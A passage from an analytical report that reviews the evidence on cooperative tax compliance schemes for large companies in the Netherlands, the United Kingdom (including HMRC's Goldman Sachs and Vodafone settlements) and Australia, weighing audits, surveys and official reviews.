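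The committee endorsed the concept of horizontal monitoring, especially for the largest companies. Stock-exchange and corporate governance rules already required those companies to maintain serious internal controls, so officials did not have to rely on good relations alone. The committee saw no need for a special statute. It was much less satisfied with the approach for medium-sized companies, because their controls did not give enough assurance and it could not say that the tax authority was following its own principles when it signed covenants with them.

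According to the Belastingdienst's *Summary of the ‘Tax supervision’ report*, the authority had launched the scheme with a short document listing its principles, but without a business case, baseline measurement or performance indicators. It did not draw up a business case for small businesses until April 2012, while the committee was at work, and the committee found it unconvincing. The committee was "surprised to discover how little" relevant information the authority had. Nobody could show what a covenant cost to negotiate and maintain, whether it had reduced the burden on medium-sized companies, or how it affected compliance and revenue.

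The missing baseline was the worst of these gaps, because nobody could fill it afterwards. Without measurements from before a company joined, a good record in 2012 could mean that the covenant had improved the company or that the company had always been careful. The committee therefore had no results on which to base its endorsement, and relied on its judgement of the design and on what participants told it.

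Tax staff also expected budget cuts to absorb any time the scheme saved. That would leave fewer auditors for companies that had no intention of complying, and fraud might then rise overall. The committee asked the authority to show that it was moving the saved capacity into vertical supervision. A year later GAO made a similar request to the IRS, but the IRS had no savings to move. The University of Exeter report *Dutch Horizontal Monitoring* (2017) found that companies and officials had become more cooperative, but that the effect on revenue and on the Dutch authority's resources was still hard to quantify.

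### Asking medium-sized companies

Huiskers-Stoop studied medium-sized companies and non-profit organisations, the group that had troubled the committee most. The Netherlands had 10,465 of them in autumn 2011. A questionnaire developed with the tax authority went to 2,971 of them, and 895 (30%) replied. Directors and financial or tax specialists answered questions about willingness to comply, certainty about the tax position, the cost of compliance, and the relationship with the authority.

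Members answered more positively than non-members. The differences in directors' opinions of the scheme remained after Huiskers-Stoop controlled for turnover, number of employees and profit status. Among the specialists, the differences in certainty and in the relationship remained, but those in compliance and cost disappeared once the analysis took account of size and type of organisation. Respondents as a whole named certainty as the main reason to join, while smaller companies more often named lower costs.

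Huiskers-Stoop concludes that horizontal monitoring probably improves all four. As with the IRS's survey of CAP members, the answers are better evidence about certainty and the relationship than about compliance, because Huiskers-Stoop recorded what people thought about compliance and no auditor checked their returns. The study also controls for size and type but not for the most obvious selection effect, the company's attitude to tax before it joined. Huiskers-Stoop acknowledges this and notes that, for a company that was already careful, joining may only formalise existing habits.

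The survey's general questions about tax are arguably a fairer test than the questions that named horizontal monitoring, because directors who chose to join the scheme have a reason to speak well of it. Huiskers-Stoop treats answers to the questions that named it as the stronger evidence because they concern the scheme directly. Huiskers-Stoop also recommends repeating the survey, since measurements at two points in time would give a better idea of whether the links are real.

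### Auditing companies without waiting for suspicion

The Stevens Committee had asked for regular research on the scheme's effects. In response, the tax authority audited a sample of large businesses specifically for research between June 2014 and September 2016. The IRS had considered such a study too burdensome to attempt. Siglé and three colleagues, including Van der Hel, who had sat on the committee, designed the audit forms and questionnaires and later analysed the results.

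The authority drew 274 companies from the country's roughly 7,000 largest for-profit businesses. An outside agency first surveyed the person responsible for tax at each company, usually a financial controller or finance director, and kept the answers anonymous. Auditors then examined the company's VAT returns for 2013 and its latest corporate income tax returns, typically for 2012. Bankruptcies, missing answers and incomplete audit reports reduced the sample to 169 companies, 47 of which had a covenant.

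The sample was not fully random, because the authority made sure to include a substantial number of covenant holders. But it did not select companies because their returns looked suspicious. This is a major advantage over ordinary audit data, which contain more errors partly because officials look where they expect to find them. Although the companies were described as "large", only 21 had a turnover above €200 million, and 55 had less than €25 million.

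Auditors found errors that had lowered the company's tax in 57% of the VAT audits and 59% of the corporate income tax audits. Siglé and colleagues measured the resulting audit adjustments by number and by total size relative to the materiality threshold, and sorted each measure into five categories. They used a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions, to estimate how the adjustments varied with the companies' survey answers.

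| Factor | Size of income tax adjustments | Number of income tax adjustments | Size of VAT adjustments | Number of VAT adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better working relationship | −0.27† | −0.29† | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Better internal controls | −0.02 | −0.16† | −0.11 | −0.22† |
| Holding a covenant | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Feeling fairly treated (direct effect) | 0.29† | 0.27† | −0.05 | 0.07 |

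*Standardised coefficients from Siglé and colleagues. A negative figure means fewer or smaller adjustments, and † marks results they treated as statistically significant.*

A standardised coefficient of −0.27 means that, other things equal, a company one standard deviation higher on the relationship scale had income tax adjustments 0.27 standard deviations smaller, a modest difference of about 0.4 of a step on the five-step scale. The relationship made no significant difference to VAT. Siglé and colleagues suggest this is because the senior managers who handle income tax also deal with the tax authority, while VAT is handled by automated systems and staff who never meet an official.

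The income tax result is less solid than it looks. Before the model accounts for other factors, the correlation between the relationship and the size of income tax adjustments is only −0.05. The larger figure appears when the model separates the relationship from the company's sense of fair treatment. These two factors are closely correlated (0.61), but the relationship is associated with smaller income tax adjustments and the sense of fair treatment with larger ones. Siglé and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this.

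They also used a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the expected direction, for the effects they had predicted. For the size of adjustments, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if no link existed) was 0.04. A two-sided test would roughly double it to about 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05. The two-sided test seems better here because the paper cites reasons why closeness might make a company more aggressive. The result for the number of income tax adjustments is significant under either test.

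### Why membership made no measurable difference

Holding a covenant had no significant effect on any of the four measures. Siglé and colleagues explain that members also reported more transparency, better controls and a better working relationship, so the scheme's benefit may already appear in the model as the effect of those factors. This is reasonable, but the simple correlations, which do not control for those factors, are also weak. Covenant holders had only slightly smaller income tax adjustments (−0.12) and almost identical VAT adjustments (−0.03), and neither correlation was significant.

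With 47 members, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. By a rough calculation, the income tax data are compatible with any correlation between about −0.27 and +0.03, which rules out a large benefit but not a smaller, useful one. Since non-members also had coordinators and access to early consultation, one would expect a small difference even if cooperation works.

In a letter to parliament, the State Secretary for Finance (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2017) gave a more favourable account of official research on large organisations, apparently the wider policy study from which these data came. According to the letter, auditors corrected the income tax returns of companies with covenants less often than those of other companies. The same was true of payroll taxes among non-profit organisations. Covenants seemed to add nothing for VAT.

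The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other, because the letter reports how often returns needed correction, while Siglé and colleagues analysed the number and size of adjustments. But a comparison at one point in time cannot support the letter's conclusion that the authority's supervision matters. The letter suggests that the duty to submit tax positions early, or the covenant's force as a "psychological contract", might explain the better returns, but it does not discuss whether those companies had filed better returns all along.

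### Fewer errors, but not smaller ones

Companies with better internal controls had fewer adjustments for both taxes, but the total size of their adjustments was not significantly smaller. They were also more transparent towards the authority (coefficient 0.48), as the OECD's theory predicts. These findings are relevant to every scheme that relies on internal controls.

Siglé and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that controls catch honest mistakes. A routine check will detect an invoice booked under the wrong VAT code. It will not stop a finance director from claiming a doubtful deduction of several million euros, because the claim is deliberate and the system will process it correctly. Senior managers may even make such decisions outside normal procedures. A large adjustment can also be innocent, if a company takes a defensible view of an unclear law and the auditor disagrees.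 Controls do little to prevent any of these cases, and a few of them can outweigh dozens of small mistakes.

The other reading, which Siglé and colleagues call "more cynical", is that good controls help a company hide deliberate errors. A company with an excellent overview of its tax affairs knows where its positions are weak and can document them in a way that satisfies an auditor. The paper cites research by Chen and others (2020) that suggests companies can use internal controls to support tax avoidance.

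If controls merely concealed large errors, auditors should have found smaller amounts at well-controlled companies, and they did not. Concealment could explain this only if those companies also committed more deliberate errors, so that the ones auditors found still added up to as much. This is possible, and concealment could also explain some of the drop in the number of adjustments.

The State Secretary's letter somewhat supports the innocent explanation. It attributes the corrections more to carelessness than to deliberate violation, and notes that some of the errors were to the company's disadvantage. But auditors can only classify the errors they find, so this evidence can't rule out successful concealment. Outside information, such as data from foreign tax authorities, would be a better test. Under either explanation, a low error count is poor evidence that a company's largest tax decisions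 are sound, so an authority that reduces its checks because of good controls should keep examining those decisions itself.

The study is also limited because it measured each company only once, so it cannot establish causation. A company with clean returns may get on well with officials because they have little to argue about. The data come from one country with its own habits of cooperation. Three of the four authors, as well as the auditors, worked for the authority whose approach the study tested. The paper's unflattering results suggest that these ties did not decide the outcome, but an independent replication would be more useful than another analysis of the same audits.

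### The redesign of 2020

The authority revised horizontal monitoring in 2018 and 2019, and since 2020 the form of supervision it offers a company has depended on the company's size. The 100 largest and most complex for-profit organisations can no longer have a covenant. Each gets an individual supervision plan, which follows the principles of horizontal monitoring where possible. According to Verouden, officials approach each company, score its transparency and the maturity of its tax control framework, and share the plan with it.

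The companies that the Stevens Committee thought best suited to the scheme no longer choose whether to join, and the authority assesses them all by the same criteria. This should remove much of the selection problem for this group. It also removes the simple comparison with similar companies outside the scheme, so any future evaluation will have to follow the same companies over time.

Companies in the next category can still ask for a covenant. They qualify by size if they meet two of three conditions for two consecutive years: assets above €20 million, more than 250 employees and turnover above €40 million. They must then pass entry tests, which Verouden summarises as being willing and able. A willing company is transparent and works with officials professionally, and an able one has a sound tax control framework. These tests correct a weakness in the old procedure, under which the detailed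 work on controls began after signing. The covenant lasts three years, and the authority evaluates it before any renewal.

Medium-sized companies can join only through a covenant between the authority and their tax adviser or accountant. This route was also open to larger companies until January 2020, according to SRA (2021), an association of Dutch accountancy firms.

Members now have more to do. The tax advisers Meijburg, in *Horizontal Monitoring Dutch Tax and Customs Administration*, tell clients to expect self-assessments, internal monitoring and statistical sampling of their own records, and ask them whether they still want to take part. Sampling improves on a description of procedures because officials can verify the results. But the Belastingdienst warns that following its published good practices on tax controls does not guarantee correct and complete returns. The 169 audits cannot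 show whether the new version works better, because they covered returns from years before the redesign.

*Evaluatie toezicht Belastingdienst* (Boog, Vroonhof and Kruis, 2024) reviewed all Dutch tax supervision from 2017 to 2023 for the tax authority, but it does not settle the matter either. It found 56 internal evaluations from those years, only a few of which concerned large organisations. Only 27 of the 56 used a control group, mostly to test measures such as reminder letters to taxpayers. Just over half of the authority's 23 types of supervisory instrument had not been evaluated. Twelve years after the Stevens Committee, the authority still did not know in detail what each instrument contributed to compliance.

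More than 60% of large organisations had at least one correction, though the amounts were relatively small. Over the same period, the tax authority met with large organisations more often and audited their books considerably less often. Boog and colleagues found that checks after filing declined across the whole authority. This concerns them because research suggests that compliance may fall when there are fewer such checks.

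## United Kingdom: private tax settlements and evidence of capture

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, adopted cooperative compliance for large businesses in 2006. HMRC assigns an official, called a customer compliance manager, to each of about 2,000 business groups, most with a UK turnover above £200 million a year. Companies do not apply to join, unlike those in the American CAP or a Dutch covenant.

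In 2010 HMRC settled long-running disputes with Goldman Sachs and Vodafone in private, and members of parliament accused it of being too close to large companies. A public auditor, a retired judge and a court then looked into what had happened. Few tax settlements have had this much scrutiny, so these are a good test of whether companies had captured a cooperative authority.

### A manager who also rates the risk

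HMRC had 168 of these managers in March 2025, each responsible for 12 businesses on average, according to *Taxing large businesses* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. The manager gets to know the business, brings in specialists on particular taxes, and tries to settle questions before the company files its return. A company planning a complicated transaction can ask for HMRC's view in advance. Disclosure is only partly voluntary, because large businesses must notify HMRC of an uncertain tax treatment if the advantage is at least £5 million.

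The manager also carries out a business risk review, which rates the company's compliance and helps HMRC decide how closely to watch it. The official who must maintain a good relationship with the company therefore also grades it. In 2024, 91% of the large businesses that HMRC surveyed called that relationship good. At the end of March 2025, HMRC rated 1,084 businesses low risk, 588 moderate, 94 moderate-high and 10 high. A low rating doesn't exempt a company from investigation, since HMRC is investigating around half of all large groups at any one time.

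Companies that behave particularly badly may go into the High Risk Corporates Programme, which brings in senior people from both sides to resolve old disputes faster. In 2010 the programme's board also had to approve large and contentious settlements.

HMRC had published rules for such settlements in its 2007 Litigation and Settlement Strategy. Officials could not settle several disputes for one undivided payment. If a dispute turned on a point of law that a court would decide entirely for one side, they could not accept part of the disputed tax as a compromise. Dave Hartnett, a senior HMRC official, wrote that year that some of these rules, including a ban on trading concessions between unrelated points, were "bright lines, not to be crossed".

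### Goldman Sachs and the missing interest

Goldman Sachs had rewarded staff with share options through a trust and argued that it owed little or no employer's National Insurance, a payroll contribution, on them. More than 20 other companies that had used the same arrangement settled in 2005, paying the contributions in full but no interest. Goldman Sachs refused those terms and continued the dispute, arguing in part that HMRC had assessed the wrong company in its group. HMRC warned that interest would continue to accrue.

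On 19 November 2010 Hartnett, by then permanent secretary for tax, and other senior officials met the bank to discuss six disputed issues. The National Audit Office's *Settling large tax disputes* (2012) lists the results. Goldman Sachs agreed to pay the contributions in full and conceded two of three technical disputes. HMRC conceded the third, dropped a possible challenge to the bank's employment arrangements, and gave up the interest. Five of the six issues were given a monetary value, each in the tens of millions of pounds.

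The High Court's *UK Uncut Legal Action Ltd v HM Revenue and Customs & Anor* (2013) sets out what went wrong. The negotiators had not consulted the lawyers litigating the case, and Hartnett wrongly remembered a legal obstacle to charging interest. They also overlooked the programme board, so they never told the bank that the deal needed the board's approval. HMRC kept no record of the meeting.

The board met on 30 November and approved everything except the waiver of interest. It wanted Goldman Sachs to pay interest from 2005, when the other companies had settled, because the bank would otherwise gain from having held out. The bank replied that it already had an agreement. It also threatened to withdraw from a voluntary code of practice on tax for banks. The Chancellor of the Exchequer had just announced that all the top 15 banks had signed the code.

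On 7 December Hartnett emailed a colleague that the risks included "major embarrassment" to the Chancellor, HMRC and the two of them. The next day a group of HMRC lawyers had difficulty justifying a settlement without interest, though HMRC's general counsel advised that the law allowed either course. Any two of HMRC's commissioners, the officials who hold its legal powers, could make the decision. On 9 December Hartnett and a second commissioner, Melanie Dawes, approved the original deal instead of correcting the mistake over interest, which Hartnett himself had made.

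### Vodafone and the £1.25 billion settlement

The National Audit Office did not name the companies whose settlements it reviewed, but Vodafone's statement, published in Comms Business' *Vodafone Group response to the National Audit Office report*, quotes the auditor's words on "Company D" as an assessment of Vodafone's own settlement.

A Vodafone subsidiary in another European country had received billions of euros in interest from other group companies and paid little or no tax on it. Britain's rules on controlled foreign companies sometimes allow HMRC to tax a British parent on a foreign subsidiary's profits. Vodafone had two defences left by 2010. It argued that reducing UK tax had not been a main purpose of the arrangement, and that a 2006 European Court of Justice ruling had narrowed the rules so much that they did not cover its subsidiary. If either argument succeeded, Vodafone would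 owe nothing on this income.

Vodafone had already lost a broader argument, that Britain could never apply these rules to a subsidiary in another member state. After it failed to get permission to take that point to the Supreme Court, it negotiated with HMRC for four months and settled the nine-year dispute for £1.25 billion. It could pay part of this over five years without interest. HMRC also agreed not to apply the rules to the subsidiary for certain future years, provided the facts and law stayed the same.

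Hartnett and another commissioner reached the agreement in principle at a meeting with the company, and the same two signed the final version. HMRC never sent the settlement to the programme board, although it met the criteria for referral. HMRC's lawyers had approved the general method for settling disputes of this type, but officials didn't ask them whether to settle this one or on what terms.

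### How the settlements became public, and three verdicts

The National Audit Office examined 27 settlements as part of its audit of HMRC's accounts. In July 2011 it reported that HMRC had used special approval arrangements for four of the largest. That year an HMRC lawyer disclosed some facts about Goldman Sachs, and whistle-blowers approached the audit office and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending.

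The committee held three hearings that autumn. HMRC refused to give it confidential information about individual companies, saying that disclosure would hinder tax collection. In December 2011 the committee's chair, Margaret Hodge, called its findings "a damning indictment" of how senior officials handled disputes with large companies, according to the UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on handling of tax disputes* (2011). Tax Journal reported that the committee had serious concerns that large companies were treated more favourably than other taxpayers. The committee also accused Hartnett of giving "imprecise, inconsistent and potentially misleading" answers, according to City A.M.'s *MPs’ fury at £25bn tax owed*.

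HMRC (2011) rejected the finding of systemic failures, saying the committee had relied on partial information. This was a fair point, but HMRC had withheld the rest of the information.

The National Audit Office then hired Sir Andrew Park, a retired High Court judge and tax specialist, to review five settlements worth £3.6 billion in total. Meanwhile UK Uncut, a group that campaigns against tax avoidance, asked the High Court to declare the Goldman Sachs settlement unlawful.

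| | Public Accounts Committee, 2011 | National Audit Office and Park, 2012 | High Court, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | HMRC's handling of large disputes | Five settlements, including both companies' | The Goldman Sachs settlement |
| Main evidence | Hearings and the auditor's 2011 report, without confidential details from HMRC | HMRC's case papers and its answers to written questions | Emails, witness statements and the 2012 review, without cross-examination |
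| Bargain | Suspected favourable treatment | All five reasonable | Not in dispute as irrational |
| Procedure | Specific and systemic failures | Serious failures, with no clear justification for special arrangements | Several errors, but no ground for declaring the decisions unlawful |

The verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because each body answered a different question. Critics charged that HMRC had made a bad deal, that it had broken its own procedures, and that large companies had captured it.

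### A bad bargain?

Park mainly asked whether HMRC had accepted less than it could have expected to get in court, given its chances of winning, the cost and the delay. For Vodafone, the answer depends on the full tax bill and HMRC's chances of winning, neither of which is known. The campaigning accountant Sikka (2011), in *Prem Sikka writes*, repeated a rumour that the bill was £6 billion, which HMRC and Vodafone both denied, and noted that Vodafone had set aside about £2.2 billion in its accounts.

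If the full bill was £2.2 billion, HMRC was better off settling for £1.25 billion unless its chance of winning in court was above roughly 57%. If the bill was £6 billion, that threshold falls to about 21%. To win, HMRC had to defeat both of Vodafone's defences. If each defence independently had a 50% chance of success, HMRC had a 25% chance of winning, and £1.25 billion would have been a fair settlement of a £5 billion claim. Park thought that Vodafone had a good chance on both arguments, so the settlement looks defensible even if the full bill was well above the company's own provision.

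It is less clear that the settlement followed HMRC's own settlement strategy, which ruled out splitting the difference in all-or-nothing cases. Vodafone owed either all of the tax on the disputed income or none of it, and HMRC accepted an amount in between. Park thought that if this counted as splitting the difference, the strategy was at fault and the settlement was no worse as a result.

The Goldman Sachs waiver is harder to defend. Park said he would not have considered it reasonable if the contributions and interest had been the only issues. He accepted it as part of a settlement of six issues, where the waiver may have persuaded the bank to concede other issues. This is plausible, but close to the horse-trading that Hartnett had ruled out in 2007. HMRC's revised 2011 strategy explicitly bars officials from conceding one issue in return for another. The National Audit Office answered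 that issues inevitably affect one another when the two sides negotiate them together.

Park's review has limits. "Reasonable" covers a range of outcomes, and he worked from HMRC's own papers, which included no notes of some of the decisive meetings. In an email that came out in the court case, Hartnett reported that the head of the National Audit Office expected the review to find nothing of substance. The judge read this as a prediction, not an instruction to staff, but it still makes the review look less independent.

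However, the auditor chose these five cases because the procedure had gone wrong, so they were likely to be worse than average. Park considered one of them relatively advantageous to HMRC. The record does not support the charge that the settlements were a bad bargain overall, though it leaves real doubt about the interest.

### A broken procedure

The record fully supports this charge, and HMRC accepts much of it. In three of the four largest settlements, at least one commissioner both negotiated and approved the deal. In one of those cases, Park thought Hartnett had to take part in the negotiations because no other commissioner had detailed tax expertise, but he also thought someone else should have approved the deal.

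These failures did damage even where the terms were reasonable. HMRC had excluded some of its specialists from the final negotiations and had not properly explained the results to them, and several concluded that the terms were too generous. The National Audit Office found that their concerns "made sense" given the little they knew. The public couldn't check the terms either, because of taxpayer confidentiality. In the Goldman Sachs case, Park thought HMRC was almost certainly bound by the mistaken agreement once its top officials had made it without mentioning the board.

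### A captured authority?

Carpenter and Moss's definition requires a repeated shift in the industry's favour that the industry worked to bring about. The Goldman Sachs case comes closest to meeting it. The bank fought for five years longer than the other companies and still paid no interest. When HMRC's board objected, the bank threatened to leave the code. Hartnett took into account both that threat and the embarrassment to the Chancellor, which HMRC later admitted was irrelevant. The files therefore document one case in which a company's pressure helped it keep a concession that HMRC's board had refused.

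The code made that pressure possible because the government had publicly celebrated the banks' signatures, so a bank could embarrass it by leaving. Members of a voluntary scheme gain this leverage whenever officials treat membership as a success in itself.

But the same files contain evidence against capture, and one doubtful waiver doesn't establish a pattern. HMRC had sued Goldman Sachs in 2003 and eventually recovered all the contributions. HMRC's board and lawyers resisted the waiver. Dawes said she was concerned about a legal challenge that HMRC might have lost, and Park agreed that HMRC was right not to reopen the deal. HMRC had also fought Vodafone through several courts, and in another of the five cases it won a complete concession on nine large foreign subsidiaries.

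The High Court did not decide this question. Mr Justice Nicol called the settlement "not a glorious episode in the history of the Revenue" but said that bad administration and illegality are separate issues. The law gives HMRC wide discretion over how to collect tax, and UK Uncut had not argued that the settlement was irrational. It also had not asked to cross-examine Hartnett, so the judge could not reject his denial that he had acted to protect his own reputation. HMRC (2013) announced that the judgment "puts to rest the fallacy that HMRC is soft on large businesses", but a ruling on the legality of one settlement cannot establish that.

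Capture is therefore unproven. A blind review of settled cases could test for it by comparing companies with and without a manager. People who allege capture in AI policy also tend to treat the three charges as one, but evidence for one charge is not evidence for the others.

### Companies near a tax office

In an American study, Kubick and colleagues (2017) measured closeness as physical distance and found more aggressive tax planning among companies near their regional tax office. This avoids a weakness of the British evidence, which comes from a few notorious settlements. Distance is also easy to measure, and a company is unlikely to choose its headquarters to be near a tax office.

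But the result cannot show that officials favoured anyone. Even if the office treats every company alike, a company might learn from local advisers, or from former tax officials it has hired, which claims auditors usually examine. Location is also not random, because large companies, specialist advisers and tax offices all tend to gather in big cities, and companies there might be more aggressive about tax anyway.

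Being located near a tax office is also different from joining a scheme that requires disclosure. The study is best read as a warning that a close relationship can give the company information about the authority, as well as the reverse. This can happen without capture, and sometimes through misconduct, as when an adviser in Australia leaked confidential tax plans.

### Separating negotiators from approvers

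In 2012 HMRC appointed a tax assurance commissioner, a senior official to oversee how it settles disputes, who was meant to have no part in individual companies' tax affairs. Caseworkers and their managers still decide most cases. If more than about £15 million of a large business's tax is in dispute, the caseworkers must put the proposed settlement to a separate board of officials, which also receives legal advice. Above £100 million, a higher board makes a recommendation, and the assurance commissioner and two other commissioners decide. Under these rules Hartnett could not have approved his own settlements.

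HMRC also reviews 400 closed cases of all sizes each year and reports the results to Parliament. Only 20 of the cases it reviewed for 2024–25 involved large businesses, and four of those had needed a board's approval. HMRC had followed the correct process in all four, but with so few cases, that result is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about half.

Two other sources provide better evidence. HMRC's large business directorate checks a random 10% of its cases every quarter and found that staff had followed the approval rules in 98.1% of them, though HMRC does not publish these reviews. The National Audit Office examined 21 large business cases itself and found that the right person or board had approved every settlement. The reform appears to have fixed the approval procedure.

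These checks provide much less evidence about the bargains. PQ Magazine's *Hands on approach works when it comes to tax collection* reported that the auditor had found no evidence of special deals. But the 2026 review did not examine whether individual companies had paid the correct amount, so it did not repeat Park's work. HMRC's records would also make a wider comparison difficult. In 2024–25, 153 appeals involving large businesses ended without a court or tribunal decision, and HMRC could not say how many it had settled, won or abandoned.

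The approvers also still work for HMRC. The Public Accounts Committee had wanted an independent assessor established by statute, and the tax lawyer Bullock argued after the UK Uncut judgment for a panel of outside scrutineers, preferably judges. Australia already has former judges review all its large settlements. HMRC's boards address the problem of people approving their own work, but they would help less if the whole organisation had become too sympathetic to large companies.

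### High returns and an unused sanction

The National Audit Office has little doubt that HMRC's work with large businesses is good value. HMRC's Large Business directorate estimates that in 2024–25 it collected or protected £15.8 billion that the state would otherwise have lost, or £95 for every £1 of its staff pay. The return is about £58 for every £1 when all of HMRC's spending on these businesses and all the resulting revenue are included. The £15.8 billion total is nearly double that of 2021–22 after inflation, but the pandemic had depressed the earlier figure. Excluding unusually large single cases, the 2024–25 total was £14.1 billion, compared with £12.4 billion in the best earlier year since 2017–18.

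These returns do not measure the effect of cooperation. They include money from ordinary investigations, and they can rise either because officials work better or because companies comply less. HMRC's estimate of the tax that large businesses fail to pay fell from £7.5 billion in 2005–06 to £5.8 billion in 2023–24, but it was as low as £3.9 billion in 2020–21.

HMRC could form a comparison group from businesses it already supervises differently. Its mid-sized business team handles about 1,000 businesses with turnovers of £200 million or more, using only parts of the cooperative approach. Between 2019 and 2025 HMRC also moved 290 businesses out of the large business directorate and 110 into it. It is monitoring those that moved recently, but says it needs more time to draw conclusions. Because HMRC chose which businesses to move, it would have to compare each one with similar businesses that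 stayed.

The other doubt is whether companies believe HMRC will punish them. Since 2016 HMRC has been able to place persistently uncooperative large businesses under "special measures", which allow it to impose further sanctions, but it has never used this power. It says that it designed the regime as a deterrent and that very bad behaviour is rare. A sanction can work without being used, as Braithwaite's pyramid of responses assumes, but only if companies believe that officials would use it. Of the 16 companies now in the High Risk Corporates Programme, one has been there since 2006 and five others for at least five years, which suggests that the threat has not been enough for every company.

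The Public Accounts Committee's *Large business tax compliance* (2026), published in July, was much more favourable than the 2011 report. According to *HMRC should consider making better use of its powers, say MPs* (2026), a summary by the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, the committee thought the approach "seems to be working well" but found HMRC reluctant to use its full powers. It also complained of a "dearth of public information" about the longest and most complex cases. HMRC planned to start piloting the approach with other types of business in September 2026.

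### Certainty for billion-pound projects

HMRC opened its Advance Tax Certainty Service on 1 July 2026. According to DWF's *HMRC's new Advance Tax Certainty Service* (2026), investors who commit at least £1 billion of qualifying spending to a UK project can get a binding statement of how HMRC will tax the project. The service covers corporation tax, VAT, the tax on land purchases and several payroll and construction rules, according to KPMG's *HMRC’s Advance Tax Certainty Service for major investment projects now live* (2026).

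An investor can meet officials before applying, and HMRC aims to answer within 90 days of the formal application, according to HMRC's *Advance tax certainty service* (2026). Bloomberg Tax's *UK Allows Tax Certainty for Big Projects Already Underway* (2026) reported that projects already in the early stages of development also qualify. Unlike CAP, the British service can give an answer while the investor can still change or cancel the project.

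Mistakes are more expensive when clearances are binding, because HMRC can't simply correct an over-generous one in a later audit. The service also exists to encourage investment, which gives officials a reason to be accommodating. The UK government intends to review the service after its first year, considering users' feedback and whether it gives projects the certainty they need. Investors can judge well whether they have that certainty, but they have little reason to report a clearance that was too generous. To find such clearances, officials who had no part in the original decisions would need to re-examine a sample.

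## Australia: from trust to checked controls

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) also began offering large companies cooperative agreements in 2005, but few companies wanted them. In 2016 it started reviewing its largest taxpayers by a common method and rating each one, whether or not they had signed an agreement. All sums in this section are in Australian dollars.

### The annual compliance arrangement

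In May 2008 the ATO launched the annual compliance arrangement, which was meant to involve less administration than the 2005 version. The Australian National Audit Office's *Annual Compliance Arrangements with Large Corporate Taxpayers* (2014) describes how it worked. A company satisfied the ATO that it governed its tax affairs soundly, and the two sides negotiated terms covering one or more of five taxes. During the year the company disclosed material tax risks as they arose. After it filed its return, both sides reviewed the year together, and the ATO aimed to sign off on the low-risk issues within five months.

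In return, the company got easier access to officials and concessions on penalties and interest. It was also excused from several other checks, including a schedule on which many large companies must list their most contestable income tax positions. The IRS uses the equivalent American form to test what CAP members have told it, so the ATO was giving up a useful check on its own members.

The ATO's sign-off was not legally binding. The ATO had not reopened any matter by 2014, but members still worried that it might. For controversial questions, they generally asked for a private ruling, which does bind the ATO. Members requested 167 private rulings in three years, mostly on the goods and services tax (GST), Australia's version of VAT.

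### What the auditors found in 2014

By July 2014 the ATO had 24 arrangements, 18 with companies and six with government bodies. It considered 158 taxpayers potentially suitable, so about 15% had joined. But six of the 24 were too small to count as suitable under the criteria then in force, and without them the share is about 11%. The ATO had first approached the 50 largest taxpayers, then the 100 largest, and had later written to invite 35 suitable companies.

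Companies that did not join mainly cited the cost. Many already had a good relationship with the ATO, and they thought its other reviews offered similar benefits for less work. The ATO replied that only 35 to 50 companies were ever likely to meet its criteria.

Neither the ATO nor the auditors had figures for what the arrangements cost. The ATO had expected a team to manage with 70% of its previous staff once an arrangement had settled down. Its staff later reported that arrangements generally took more resources than other ways of supervising large companies, and internal reviews concluded that the arrangements were often not cost-effective for the ATO. These conclusions rest on staff opinion, but they match the American experience with CAP.

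The Australian National Audit Office interviewed 25 current and former members, who were generally satisfied. They described a less adversarial relationship and faster answers to simple questions. There was much less evidence on compliance. The ATO had begun an evaluation in 2012 and still had only interim findings in August 2014. Only one of its compliance teams reported that a company had changed its original position on how a tax applied. The ATO said effects on revenue and compliance were hard to measure, but the auditors pointed out that data were available to compare members' tax before and after they joined.

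The records were also poor. The ATO told the auditors that members had made 41 income tax disclosures in 2013–14, on transactions worth about $13.7 billion. The auditors could not readily confirm these transactions from the ATO's files, and in many cases they could not tell how officials had responded. For three members, the ATO could not find all the documents. In one member's arrangement, the steering committee was made up of the same people as the working group whose work it approved.

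The ATO checked members' GST systems every year, but for income tax it usually accepted a letter from the company as confirmation of sound governance. It reasoned that GST errors come from faulty systems, while income tax disputes usually come from different readings of the law. The distinction is fair, but it meant the ATO relied on companies' own assurances about their controls for the tax that raised the most contentious questions.

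The ATO had also never decided whether the arrangements were meant to improve companies with mediocre compliance or to reward companies that already had a good record. The two aims require admitting different companies.

### One justified trust review

The ATO introduced justified trust reviews for its largest taxpayers in 2016, taking the idea from the OECD, according to the ATO's *Top 100 justified trust program*. A company does not apply for a review. Annual compliance arrangements still exist, but the ATO now rates their members by the same method. In 2026 this "top 100" population consisted of 82 economic groups, and such groups paid 37% of all corporate income tax on 2024 returns. The ATO's *Top 100 engagement* (2026) lists four things that officials look for evidence about:

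- whether the company has a working system for governing its tax risks
- whether it uses any arrangement that the ATO has publicly warned about
- whether it has correctly taxed its new, large or unusual transactions
- why its accounting profit differs from its taxable income

Suppose a mining company enters the top 100. Officials first compare its tax controls with the ATO's published guide. A company reaches stage 1 if it can show that a tax control framework exists, stage 2 if the framework is well designed, and stage 3 if independent testing shows that it works in practice. This company's board has approved a framework but has no plan for testing it, a common reason companies don't get past stage 1.

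The company also borrows from a foreign affiliate, and the ATO has published warnings about some loans of this kind. Officials ask for evidence that an independent lender would have offered similar terms, and the company has little. The company bought another mine during the year, so officials examine that purchase in full. They accept its tax treatment.

For the fourth area, they compare the company's tax with its profit. If the company earned $1 billion and paid $240 million in tax, its effective rate was 24%, below the standard corporate rate of 30%. The company has to explain the $60 million difference, and in this example it shows that the difference came from past losses and a research concession.

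A high rating requires officials to be satisfied about more than 90% of the company's tax and economic activity. The company must also pass seven other tests, including stage 2 governance, no flagged risk that needs further action, and cooperative behaviour. This company fails on governance, so it gets a medium rating. The ATO's report records which evidence is missing and when officials will look at it.

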